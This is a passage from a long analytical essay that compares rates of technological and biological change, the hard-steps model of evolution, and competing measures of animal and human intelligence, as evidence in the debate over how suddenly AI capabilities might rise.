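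Rates averaged 4,709 darwins for the objects and 3,187 for the animals. But the rates for objects also fell as the interval lengthened, so these averages partly reflect the intervals in each collection. To compare the two groups at the same interval, Perreault fitted a line to log rate against log interval for each, using a statistical model that allowed for several rates coming from the same study. The slope was about −0.6 for objects and −0.8 for animals.

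| Interval | Objects | Animals | Objects ÷ animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 darwins (2.2% change) | 14,707 darwins (1.5% change) | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 349 darwins (42% change) | 61 darwins (6% change) | 5.7 |

At an interval of about a month the two lines meet, with a typical change of 1 percent for both.

When the intervals differ, the same fitted lines can make either objects or animals appear to change faster. Objects measured over one year change 361 times as fast as animals measured over 1,000 years. If the objects are measured over 1,000 years and the animals over one, the animals change 42 times as fast. Comparing brain growth in human ancestors, which fossils record over hundreds of thousands of years, with an AI trend fitted to two or three years would create a similar mismatch.

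Perreault also repeated the analysis with time measured in generations, counting 20 years as a human generation and excluding the fossils because he had no good generation times for them. Objects changed faster per generation than animals did at every interval. This matters because animals that evolve visibly within a few years tend to be short-lived, whereas culture lets people change their equipment at a similar speed while living long lives and raising children slowly.

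The exact ratios should be treated with caution. Some of the quick changes in animals may come from food or living conditions rather than genetic change, which would make their rates fall more steeply as the measurement period lengthens. The archaeological rates probably miss the fastest cultural changes. When a style of pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the potters had new ideas or new people had moved in, so Perreault used only populations that seemed to have stayed in one place. Archaeologists may also fail to recognise an object as a descendant of an older one if it has changed enough.

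Correcting for the interval also does not remove measurement error. If archaeologists and biologists both make errors of around 1 percent, their results will look alike over very short intervals, however different the true rates are. The similarity at one month could therefore be mostly due to measurement error. The gap at 1,000 years is harder to attribute to error, because a typical change of 42 percent is far larger than 1 percent.

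The most serious limitation is that Perreault measured size. A longer spear point is not necessarily better, and thinner pot walls may be a technical advance or just a fashion. He leaves open whether his result extends to social institutions, languages or the performance of information technology.

### Claims about technology after the correction

Human-made objects still change faster than animal bodies when both are measured over equal intervals, by a factor of about six at 1,000 years. Mismatched intervals can suggest a much larger ratio. Changes in objects also accumulate more over time. In Perreault's fitted lines, objects change about 16 times as much in 1,000 years as in one year, while animals change only about four times as much. If objects changed at a steady rate in one direction, they would change 1,000 times as much.

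The claim that technological change sped up throughout prehistory and history is less well supported. Older archaeological finds tend to be further apart in time, which lowers their measured rates of change. Perreault thinks this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration in the archaeological record. Technology may still have accelerated, but the case for it would be stronger if it compared rates over equal intervals, such as one century with another.

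Improvements that continue in the same direction pass the test most easily. If the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles every year and a half for thirty years, it grows about a million times. The rate is 460,000 darwins whether measured over the first three years or all thirty, because the growth never reverses. Perreault's line for animals gives about 970 darwins at thirty years, so transistor density would change nearly 500 times as fast as a typical animal dimension. Measurement error could not produce such a gap, since an error of 10 percent is tiny compared with a millionfold increase.

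That comparison still depends on what people choose to measure. O'Meara and Beaulieu point out that biologists study water fleas over a summer because they expect to see change in them, and compare dinosaurs across 98 million years because the animals remained similar enough to compare. Engineers likewise keep records of transistor density because it has grown so fast. Keyboard width has hardly changed in the same decades, so a comparison based on it would make technology seem to change more slowly than many animals.

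## What evolution's timing can show about difficulty

People often infer that the longer evolution took to produce something, the harder it was to produce. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) reasons this way about hominins, the human lineage after its split from that of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky sees no sign that each further improvement in hominin brains took evolution ten times as long as the last, and so no sign of diminishing returns to intelligence. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* recalls a similar argument from 2002, that the faster life appeared on Earth, the more probable it is on other planets.

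But Earth is a single case, and not a random one, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study their past. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve gradually up to human level, and most planets with life produce something like people. Under Hard Intelligence, evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces intelligence. Either way, every civilisation that studies its past will find that evolution produced it, so the fact that humans evolved cannot show which hypothesis is true. The dates of earlier steps in human evolution might reveal more, but the same selection effect distorts them.

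### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, which is close to the roughly 10 billion years for which the Sun burns its main fuel. This is an odd coincidence, because the Sun's fuel supply has no obvious connection with how fast brains evolve. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence typically takes either much less time to evolve than a star lasts, or much more. If it took much less, humans should have appeared when the Earth was young. He concluded that it takes much more, and that the Earth is one of the few planets where intelligence evolved in time.

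In Carter's model, life must pass through a series of essential steps in order. A step is hard if its expected wait is far longer than T, how long the planet stays habitable, and easy if the wait is far shorter. Carter worked out the timing for steps of equal difficulty, and the economist Robin Hanson then found that it also holds for steps of unequal difficulty. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), he concludes that on planets where intelligence evolves, all the hard steps have similar durations.

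The reason is fairly simple. Suppose a step has a constant chance λ of happening each year, so that its expected wait is 1/λ years. The probability density of a wait of length t is λe^(−λt). For a hard step, λt stays close to zero for any t below T, so the density is almost exactly λ throughout. On the rare planets where a hard step happens in time, it is therefore about as likely to happen early as late. For n hard steps, the density of any set of dates is λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ, which is the same for every set that falls in the right order within T. Counting only the planets that succeed means dividing by the total chance of success, which contains the same product, so the λs cancel. The dates then behave like n points thrown at random onto a line of length T. They cut the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length:

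expected gap = T ÷ (n + 1)

The last piece is the time left between the final step and the end of habitability.

If T = 5.5 billion years and n = 5, the expected gap is 917 million years, and the fifth step comes on average after 4.58 billion years, close to the Earth's present age. If each step has an expected wait of 100 billion years, all five happen in time on about four planets in a billion. If one step is instead a thousand times harder, with an expected wait of 100 trillion years, only about four planets in a trillion succeed, but the expected gaps on those planets are still 917 million years. An observer on one of them could not tell from the dates which step was the hardest.

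Easy steps are different, because selection barely affects them. Shulman and Bostrom quote Hanson's comparison with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have expected times of 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours, and we hear only about successful attempts. In those attempts, the two easiest locks take about their usual times, while each of the others takes roughly a quarter of an hour, as would a lock with an expected time of a million years.

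These are averages, and the gaps in a single history can be quite uneven. In the five-step example, the standard deviation of a gap is about 775 million years, or 85 percent of its mean. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953 to describe how tumours arise from a series of unlikely mutations, and data on the timing of cancer confirm it. Those researchers can study many patients, but we have only one history of life on Earth.

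### From evolution's luck to the difficulty of AI

Shulman and Bostrom examined the argument that if a blind process produced human intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely hard, and clever people should be able to solve it too. This argument fails under Hard Intelligence. Copying evolution might then require rerunning it on a vast number of simulated planets, and Cotra's evolution anchor, which counts the computation on one planet, would be far too low.

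How worrying this possibility is depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand will exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, and existing does not favour either outcome. Under the self-indication assumption, existing is evidence that there are many observers, so the thousand are a hundred times as likely as the ten. Applied to evolution, self-indication means that someone who began equally confident in the two hypotheses should consider Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence, which would outweigh even extremely strong contrary evidence. But it also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also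 consider what the evidence shows without self-indication.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, is one kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and elephants may be roughly as clever as the non-human great apes. Any intelligent observers will find that their own lineage evolved intelligence, however unlikely that was, but they need not find other clever lineages. These cases therefore count against the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to clever animals.

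They do not show that the whole path was easy. All these animals inherited nerve cells, which evolved only once, and perhaps some obscure genetic mechanism that was just as improbable. Their brains may also work in ways that do not scale to human-level thought, much as a chess program cannot easily learn other tasks. Above all, no second species has reached human level. In a set of slides, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human intelligence evolves fairly easily, reaching it from the level of chimpanzees and crows is a hard step, or the wormlike ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible brain.

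Timing also limits how much luck could have been involved. The more hard steps there were, the closer the last one should fall to the end of the planet's habitability. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion habitable years left, only 21 percent of planets with intelligent life would have produced it as early as the Earth did. By the same formula, a hundred hard steps would reduce that share to about one in five billion. Luck can therefore explain a few great leaps, but ordinary natural selection must have produced the other advances. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the optimistic argument retains moderate support. It also depends on the separate premise that engineers can match what evolution achieved without extraordinary luck.

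### Rare luck or a slow planet

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate how hard it was for life, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei), sexual reproduction and intelligence to arise. They began by giving equal weight to every power of ten, from minutes to 10¹⁹ years, for the expected wait for each step. They then updated on when each step happened on Earth, taking into account that only planets where intelligence evolved have observers. After the update, the probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1 percent chance of producing intelligence fell from 18 percent to 0.03 percent.

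The dates rule out very quick steps but cannot distinguish a slow step from an almost impossible one, so the result depends heavily on the longest wait considered possible before looking at the dates. If that limit were about 16 billion years, there would be a 10 percent probability that intelligence has a better than one in ten chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a low limit is unreasonable because so little is known about these transitions. They also acknowledge that the self-indication assumption would reverse their result, as would a model that explained the long delays without chance.

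Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose such a model, suggesting that there were no hard steps and that each transition had to wait until the Earth's surface could support it. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have survived during the first 91 percent of the Earth's history. Eukaryotes and animals needed less oxygen, but probably could not have appeared in the first half of that history.

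Supporters of hard steps point out that these transitions seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that other instances may have died out without trace, or that the first lineage to succeed may have prevented a second from doing so. For example, eukaryotes acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long believed this had happened only once, until they found an amoeba whose ancestors had done it again around 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know they had existed. Human-level intelligence may likewise have evolved several times among hominins before one species drove out the rest. Mills and colleagues claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

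Hanson's reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), grants that any single step might have waited for oxygen. He objects that the alternative would make it a remarkable coincidence that the great transitions are roughly evenly spaced, with gaps about as long as the billion years or so that remain. The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, found six candidates with gaps of 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, but he preferred six partly because that number fitted the spacing. Some later researchers have used even spacing to test which events qualify as hard steps, so their lists cannot also confirm the model. The remaining time is better evidence because nobody selected it, but it is a single data point.

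*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two explanations by adding to the hard steps model periods in which the next step is impossible because the planet is still changing. If these delays total 1.5 billion years, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to two or three. Watson counts the origin of human abilities as one of these steps, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. A lack of oxygen does not explain the late arrival of humans well, because there had been enough for people for about 400 million years, nearly 60 times as long as it took chimpanzee-like ancestors to evolve into modern humans.

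### The short gap between apes and humans

Whether seven million years is too short for a hard step depends on when the wait began. With five hard steps in T = 5.5 billion years, the chance that a given gap lasts no longer than s is 1 − (1 − s/T)⁵. The table gives this chance for four possible starting points.

| Start of the wait for human intelligence | Length of the wait | Chance that a hard step takes no longer |
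|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 7 million years | 0.6% |
| Vertebrates on land | 340 million years | 27% |
| Watson's earliest date for a technological species | 500 million years | 38% |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.2 billion years | 71% |

If the wait began with the split from chimpanzees, the short gap is strong evidence of an easy step. An easy step that takes seven million years on average would finish within that time in 63 percent of cases, about a hundred times as often as a hard one. But people pick the split as the starting point by looking back from humans to their closest living relatives. If a lucky change could have happened in any large-brained animal, the wait had already lasted hundreds of millions of years, and the lineage in which it finally happened would still have had close relatives. The short gap is then almost no evidence of how improbable the change was.

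A hard step can also look quick if the opportunity for it is brief. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) suggest in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that this happens when a step competes with a faster change that leads to a dead end. Suppose ape-like species typically die out or become too specialised within ten million years, while the step to human intelligence has an expected wait of 100 billion years. The step will then almost never happen, but when it does, it will take ten million years on average.

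The gap is much better evidence against several hard steps. According to the table, the chance that the last two of five hard steps fell within seven million years of each other is only 0.6 percent, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the common ancestor. Yudkowsky's argument therefore partly holds. If hominin brains improved many times in that period, nearly all of the improvements were easy steps. Easy steps take about their usual times, so their pace does indicate how difficult they were.

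Even an easy step may have been slower than the human record suggests, because other animals had the same seven million years. If ten lineages had begun with similar abilities and equal chances, and the first succeeded after seven million years, the best estimate of the time any one of them would need is 70 million years.

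## How the definition of intelligence shapes the curve

How much more intelligent humans became after they split from chimpanzees depends on how intelligence is measured. Fossils and genes can date the split, but they cannot show the size of that increase. The same series of animals or machines can rise steadily on one scale and sharply on another.

### Scales that give only an order

An ordinal scale ranks things but does not measure the gaps between them. On the Mohs scale of hardness, for example, a mineral gets a higher number than the minerals it can scratch. Diamond is 10, corundum 9 and talc 1, but this does not mean the gap in hardness between diamond and corundum is a ninth of the gap between diamond and talc. Everyday judgments of intelligence are ordinal too. Nearly everyone ranks mice below chimpanzees and chimpanzees below humans, but few could say which gap is larger.

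An ordinal scale cannot show whether progress was smooth, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose the scores are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ at times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, and a function f gives each score a new label:

- for a straight line, let f(xᵢ) = tᵢ for every i;
- for a sudden jump, let f(xᵢ) = tᵢ up to some point k, and f(xᵢ) = tᵢ + 1,000,000 after it.

Both sets of labels keep the original order, so on an ordinal scale they are as valid as the original scores. The point k can be anywhere, so the jump could fall between apes and humans or between worms and fish. Relabelling preserves only the order and the dates. Seven million years still passed between two levels of ability, but an ordinal scale cannot show that the levels were far apart.

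On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal gaps between values represent equal differences in what is being measured. The values can be converted to other units only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant, which leaves the shape of a curve unchanged. If a room warms from 10 to 20 to 40 degrees Celsius, the second rise is twice the first. In Fahrenheit the readings are 50, 68 and 104, and the second rise is still twice the first.

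Quantities with a natural unit, such as dollars or neurons, also have curves with a definite shape. This is an advantage of Christiano's takeoff test, which uses world output. But the unit determines only the shape of that quantity's own curve. Someone who uses neuron counts to measure intelligence still has to decide whether equal gains in intelligence come from adding a billion neurons each time or from doubling the number.

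### An AI whose IQ triples

Scott Alexander imagines an AI that starts with an IQ of 0.1 and triples it every year. The shape of its progress curve depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line. On a scale of IQ points, it gets steeper, because the AI gains 10 points in the year it goes from 5 to 15 and 134 in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

The share of people the AI outperforms gives a third curve. Psychologists set IQ scores by ranking people and fitting the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, someone with an IQ of 15 outscores fewer than one person in a hundred million, someone with an IQ of 66 outscores about 1 percent of people, and someone with an IQ of 200 outscores everyone alive. By this measure, the AI stays near zero for years and then goes from 1 percent to 100 percent in one year.

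IQ scores come from ranks, so tripling an IQ means nothing in itself, and the example works only if some hidden quantity is tripling. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky accepts that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which metric to plot. This is a small concession because, as the relabelling proof shows, any past rise looks gradual on some metric. A smooth curve is evidence of smooth progress only if there was a prior reason to choose its metric, or if the curve goes on to predict new results.

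### Brain size

The encephalization quotient (EQ) is an animal's brain size divided by the size expected for its body weight:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (c × body massᵇ)

An animal's encephalization quotient (EQ) is the ratio of its brain size to the size expected for its body, which researchers estimate from data on many species. In the 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander used EQ to compare mice, chimpanzees and humans, which have EQs of 0.5, 2.5 and 7.5. Humans are further from chimpanzees than chimpanzees are from mice if the EQs are subtracted (5 points against 2), but closer if they are divided (3 times against 5). Alexander said he did not know which comparison to use.

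The result also depends on the exponent b. Biologists have argued for 0.67, on the theory that brains scale with the body's surface area, and for 0.75, on the theory that they scale with energy use. Alexander's figures are consistent with an exponent of about 0.67. Assuming body weights of 20 grams for a mouse, 45 kilograms for a chimpanzee and 65 kilograms for a person, changing the exponent to 0.75 reduces the ratio between chimpanzees and mice from 5 to about 2.7, but the ratio between humans and chimpanzees only from 3 to 2.9. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is then the larger of the two by ratio too. The comparison group also matters. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives the human EQ as seven relative to other mammals but three relative to other primates.

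*Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) found that neither exponent fits data on 1,504 mammal species well. Brain size rises more slowly with body size among large mammals than among small ones, even on logarithmic scales, so the usual formula underrates large animals. With a curve that allows for this, relative brain size on the branch leading to humans changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals. Even so, this change continued a trend towards larger brains that had run through the primates for more than 55 million years.

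EQ also ranks some animals implausibly. African elephants have an EQ of 1.3, about the same as camels and squirrels. Capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, although the apes behave more flexibly.

### Counting neurons

Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, tested another possibility, that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons. They found that an elephant's brain, which is about three times as heavy as a human brain, also has three times as many neurons, 257 billion. But 97.5 percent of these are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain with a large role in controlling movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with an average of 16.3 billion in humans. The researchers concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex could explain why people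 are cleverer than elephants.

This measure also explains why crows can be clever with tiny brains, since birds pack their neurons densely. But Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* points out that pilot whales apparently have about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice as many as people. Evidence from within species is also mixed. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* reports that guppies bred for different brain sizes showed the expected link between neurons and performance but laboratory mice did not, and it calls the evidence ambiguous even for primates.

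The table compares the step from monkeys to apes with the step from apes to humans. The whole-brain figures come from *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* for macaques and from *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* for chimpanzees and humans. The cortical figures for rhesus monkeys and gorillas come from *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*.

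| Measure | Values | Step up to apes | Step from apes to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ | mouse 0.5, chimpanzee 2.5, human 7.5 | +2, or 5 times | +5, or 3 times |
| Neurons in the whole brain | macaque 6.4 billion, chimpanzee 28 billion, human 86 billion | +22 billion, or 4.4 times | +58 billion, or 3.1 times |
| Neurons in the cortex | rhesus monkey 1.7 billion, gorilla 8.9 billion, human 16.3 billion | +7.2 billion, or 5.2 times | +7.4 billion, or 1.8 times |

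The human step is the smaller one in every row when measured as a ratio, but when measured as a difference it is much larger in two rows and about equal in the third. The last row is also uncertain, because studies reviewed in *The uniqueness of the human brain* put the average number of human cortical neurons at 10.2, 16.5 or 21 billion. The step from gorillas to humans could therefore be from about 1 billion to 12 billion neurons.

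Yudkowsky uses these ratios to argue that intelligence rose suddenly. As Astral Codex Ten retells it, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second step had dramatic results. The figures above, 4.4 and 3.1, support the claim that the two steps were similar. On this argument, human abilities jumped although the brain grew continuously. Checking whether they did requires measuring abilities directly.

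### Testing children and apes

The best-known attempt to do this is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007). Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward as cups changed places or choosing the larger of two amounts. The other six were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by a similar margin in both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues expected them to lead only in the social tasks, because they think humans evolved special skills for learning from their group.

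| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to a cup with a reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children did about as well as the chimpanzees in the physical tasks and twice as well in the social ones. The measured gap between the species could therefore have ranged from almost none, if the battery had only physical tasks, to very large, if it had only copying tasks. The children were also better at finding a reward by its noise, so Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

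Herrmann and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute percentages, because guessing raised scores in some tasks. The noise task had two cups, so a guess was right half the time. If a subject knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/2. By this formula, the children knew the answer in 70 percent of trials and the chimpanzees in 22 percent. On the same trials, the children's score is 1.4 times the chimpanzees' before correcting for guesses and 3.2 times after.

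Other researchers have given the battery to monkeys and lemurs. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested macaques and baboons and found that chimpanzees beat the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, added three species of lemur. Across all seven species of apes, monkeys and lemurs, overall scores on the social tasks did not differ significantly, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times as large as a mouse lemur's. On a graph of social scores against brain size, the line would be flat from lemurs to apes and then double at human toddlers.

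This is the most abrupt curve from any of these measures, but it may reflect the tests more than the animals. Schmitt and colleagues note that the battery was built around human skills and so may understate the differences between other species. Fichtel and colleagues do not believe that lemurs are as clever as apes, and suspect that some of the tasks are too easy or too hard to separate the species. For instance, some fish and insects have comparable number skills, and lemurs may be too clumsy for the copying task, which requires shaking a tube or pushing a stick into it.

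The conditions of testing may also favour children. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* objects that studies of this kind usually test apes in cages and children outside them, and that the two groups differ in age and preparation. Herrmann and colleagues partly addressed this by having the children sit behind a window too, but each child had a parent in the room and an experimenter of their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no sign that a human experimenter put apes at a disadvantage.

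The choice of age has a larger effect. Most of the apes were well past infancy (the chimpanzees averaged ten years old and the orangutans six), while the children were years away from school. Educated adults would presumably have beaten the apes at nearly everything, including the stick task. Testing toddlers instead leaves out most of what people learn from their culture.

### Two general definitions

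Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, tried to avoid any particular list of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined the intelligence of an agent π, which could be an animal or a machine, as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within fixed limits. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, and success in simple ones counts most.

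The formula gives a number as well as a rank, so in principle it could determine the shape of the curve. The weights fall extremely fast as programs get longer. An environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, and one with a 100-bit program about one in 10³⁰. If humans outperform apes mainly in complicated environments, such as those that reward metalworking, the two could have almost identical scores, and the curve would barely rise from apes to humans. A different programming language could reverse this, because a language with a short command for furnaces and ores would give metalworking much more weight. In practice, nobody can calculate a chimpanzee's score, because no general method exists for computing K.

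In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by skill, because a system with enough built-in knowledge or practice can become highly skilled at almost any task. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its initial knowledge, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differed from that experience. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and master a game equally well, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent.

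By this definition, an engineer's ability to design a bridge is weak evidence of intelligence, because it took many years of teaching. The copying task is more relevant, since it tests what a child or an ape gains from watching a demonstration, and humans lead by a very large margin. But a child's readiness to copy may be partly inborn, in which case it would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's definition and the lead would shrink. Fichtel and colleagues suggest a related test, in which each animal continues until it gets, say, 80 percent of trials right. The score would be the number of trials, which is a natural unit, but an animal that never reaches 80 percent would have no finite score, so the gap would be infinite for any skill that only humans can learn.

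### Power over the environment

The case for a sudden rise usually relies on what humans have achieved, such as farms, cities and nuclear weapons. Population is a crude measure of this power. There are more than eight billion people and a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, but most of that gap is recent. Perhaps several million people were alive just before farming began, about 12,000 years ago, and their brains were much like ours. Nearly all human population growth therefore came without a comparable change in the brain.

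Large achievements can also appear suddenly even when the underlying skills improve gradually. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees cannot build even a poor nuclear plant because the job requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else at once. Suppose a project has 100 parts and fails if any part fails. A team that gets each part right 90 percent of the time completes the project about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent per part it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. A count of finished projects would therefore show a sudden jump in ability, although the team was already good at each part.

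### Individuals and groups

The human case looks abrupt when measured by population, technology or tests of learning from others. It looks gradual when measured by neuron ratios or how toddlers and apes handle physical problems. EQ can support either view, depending on the exponent and on whether one compares species by subtracting or dividing. Much of this pattern makes sense if individual humans are only moderately cleverer than apes but human groups are far more capable. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

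A simple model shows how a group can pull ahead without cleverer members. Suppose each generation invents d new techniques and passes on a share f of everything it knows. Its stock of knowledge eventually settles at

d ÷ (1 − f)

If f is 10 percent, the stock is only 1.1 times what one generation invents. At 86 percent it is 7 times as much, and at 99 percent, 100 times. At 100 percent the stock grows without limit. The values of 10 and 86 percent come from the copying task and are only illustrative, since nobody knows what share of their techniques early humans passed on. Every group in this model is equally inventive, and a steady improvement in teaching and copying alone produces an explosive rise in what the group knows.

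Archaeological evidence also suggests that a group's achievements can change greatly while individual ability stays about the same. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* finds that the marks people made in Central Europe over 40,000 years ago could carry about as much information as the earliest forerunner of cuneiform, though less than later scripts. If so, people had the mental capacity for such a system tens of thousands of years before they had writing.

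Comparisons between AI and human evolution have to match individuals with individuals and groups with groups. An AI system trained on a large body of human writing starts with knowledge that took people thousands of years to accumulate, so its test scores are not comparable with those of an untaught ape or even a toddler.

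## The species between apes and modern humans

Only living animals can be tested, so comparisons of ability are between living apes and living people. Every species between them is extinct, which is partly why the difference in ability looks like a leap. Chimpanzees also usually stand in for the common ancestor, although their line has been evolving for as long as ours since the two separated.

Using chimpanzees as a stand-in for the common ancestor does little harm when measuring brain size. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) reports that chimpanzee brains average 405 ml, while *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, a seven-million-year-old species from Chad that may be the earliest known hominin, had a brain of 360 to 370 ml. Chimpanzees are a worse guide to the ancestor's hands. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reports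 that the ancestor probably had long thumbs relative to its fingers, which help people grip stone flakes and which chimpanzees lack. If so, chimpanzees' hands changed in this respect, and comparing human hands with theirs exaggerates how much human hands changed. The ancestor's behaviour left no trace, but researchers assume that it used tools to get food because chimpanzees and humans both do.

### Filling the gap with skulls

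Brains do not fossilise, but the volume inside a skull is a good guide to the size of the brain it held. The table gives some of the volumes that Tattersall and colleagues list.

| Species | Approximate age | Average volume | Range | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years | 360–370 ml | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus anamensis* | 3.8 million years | 370 ml | – | 1 |
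| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years | 446 ml | 387–550 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million years | 609 ml | 509–687 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.6–1.5 million years | 825 ml | 750–900 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 years | 959 ml | 780–1,225 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years | 1,227 ml | 1,165–1,325 ml | 6 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Paleolithic | 50,000–12,000 years | 1,499 ml | 1,285–1,775 ml | 29 |
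| *Homo sapiens*, today | – | 1,330 ml | 1,250–1,730 ml | over 500 |

No average brain size in the table is more than 37 percent above the one before it, whereas comparing only living species would show a single jump from the chimpanzee's brain to a human brain 3.3 times as large. Individual skulls vary enough that, with those from Dmanisi in Georgia (546 to 775 ml) included, the ranges of successive groups overlap all the way from 387 to 1,775 ml.

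The species in the table do not form a single line of descent. *Homo erectus* still lived in Java about 110,000 years ago, long after *Homo sapiens* had appeared in Africa. Brains also did not grow in every lineage. *Homo naledi*, a southern African species, had a brain of about 512 ml some 300,000 years ago. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of 426 ml, hardly larger than a chimpanzee's, only about 100,000 years ago.

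### Where the count of brain growth begins

The earliest hominins had about 350 ml and the people of the late Paleolithic 1,499 ml, a fourfold increase in seven million years. As a rate, this is

(ln 1,499 − ln 350) ÷ 7 = 0.21 log units per million years

or 0.21 darwins, which would double the brain every 3.3 million years. If the count ends with people today, whose brains are about 11 percent smaller, the rate falls to 0.19.

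Most studies cover a period that starts much later and find about twice that rate. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, fitted trends to 14 series of skulls that other researchers had published. The earliest published series, from 1984, covers the last 2.5 million years and gave a rate of 0.45, which would double brain size every 1.5 million years.

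The shorter interval explains little of this difference, although rates do rise as intervals shorten in other cases. One of the series covers only 1.8 million years and has a rate of 0.39, lower than the 0.42 that Gingerich found for all the skulls combined, which cover 3.2 million. The average rates of the longer and shorter series did not differ significantly. The rate for the whole span is low because it includes almost four million years in which brains barely grew. From 350 ml to the 446 ml of *Australopithecus afarensis*, the rate was about 0.06, and since then it has been around 0.4. Neither 0.21 nor 0.45 is wrong, but 0.21 averages two very different periods and describes neither.

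### Steady growth or growth in steps

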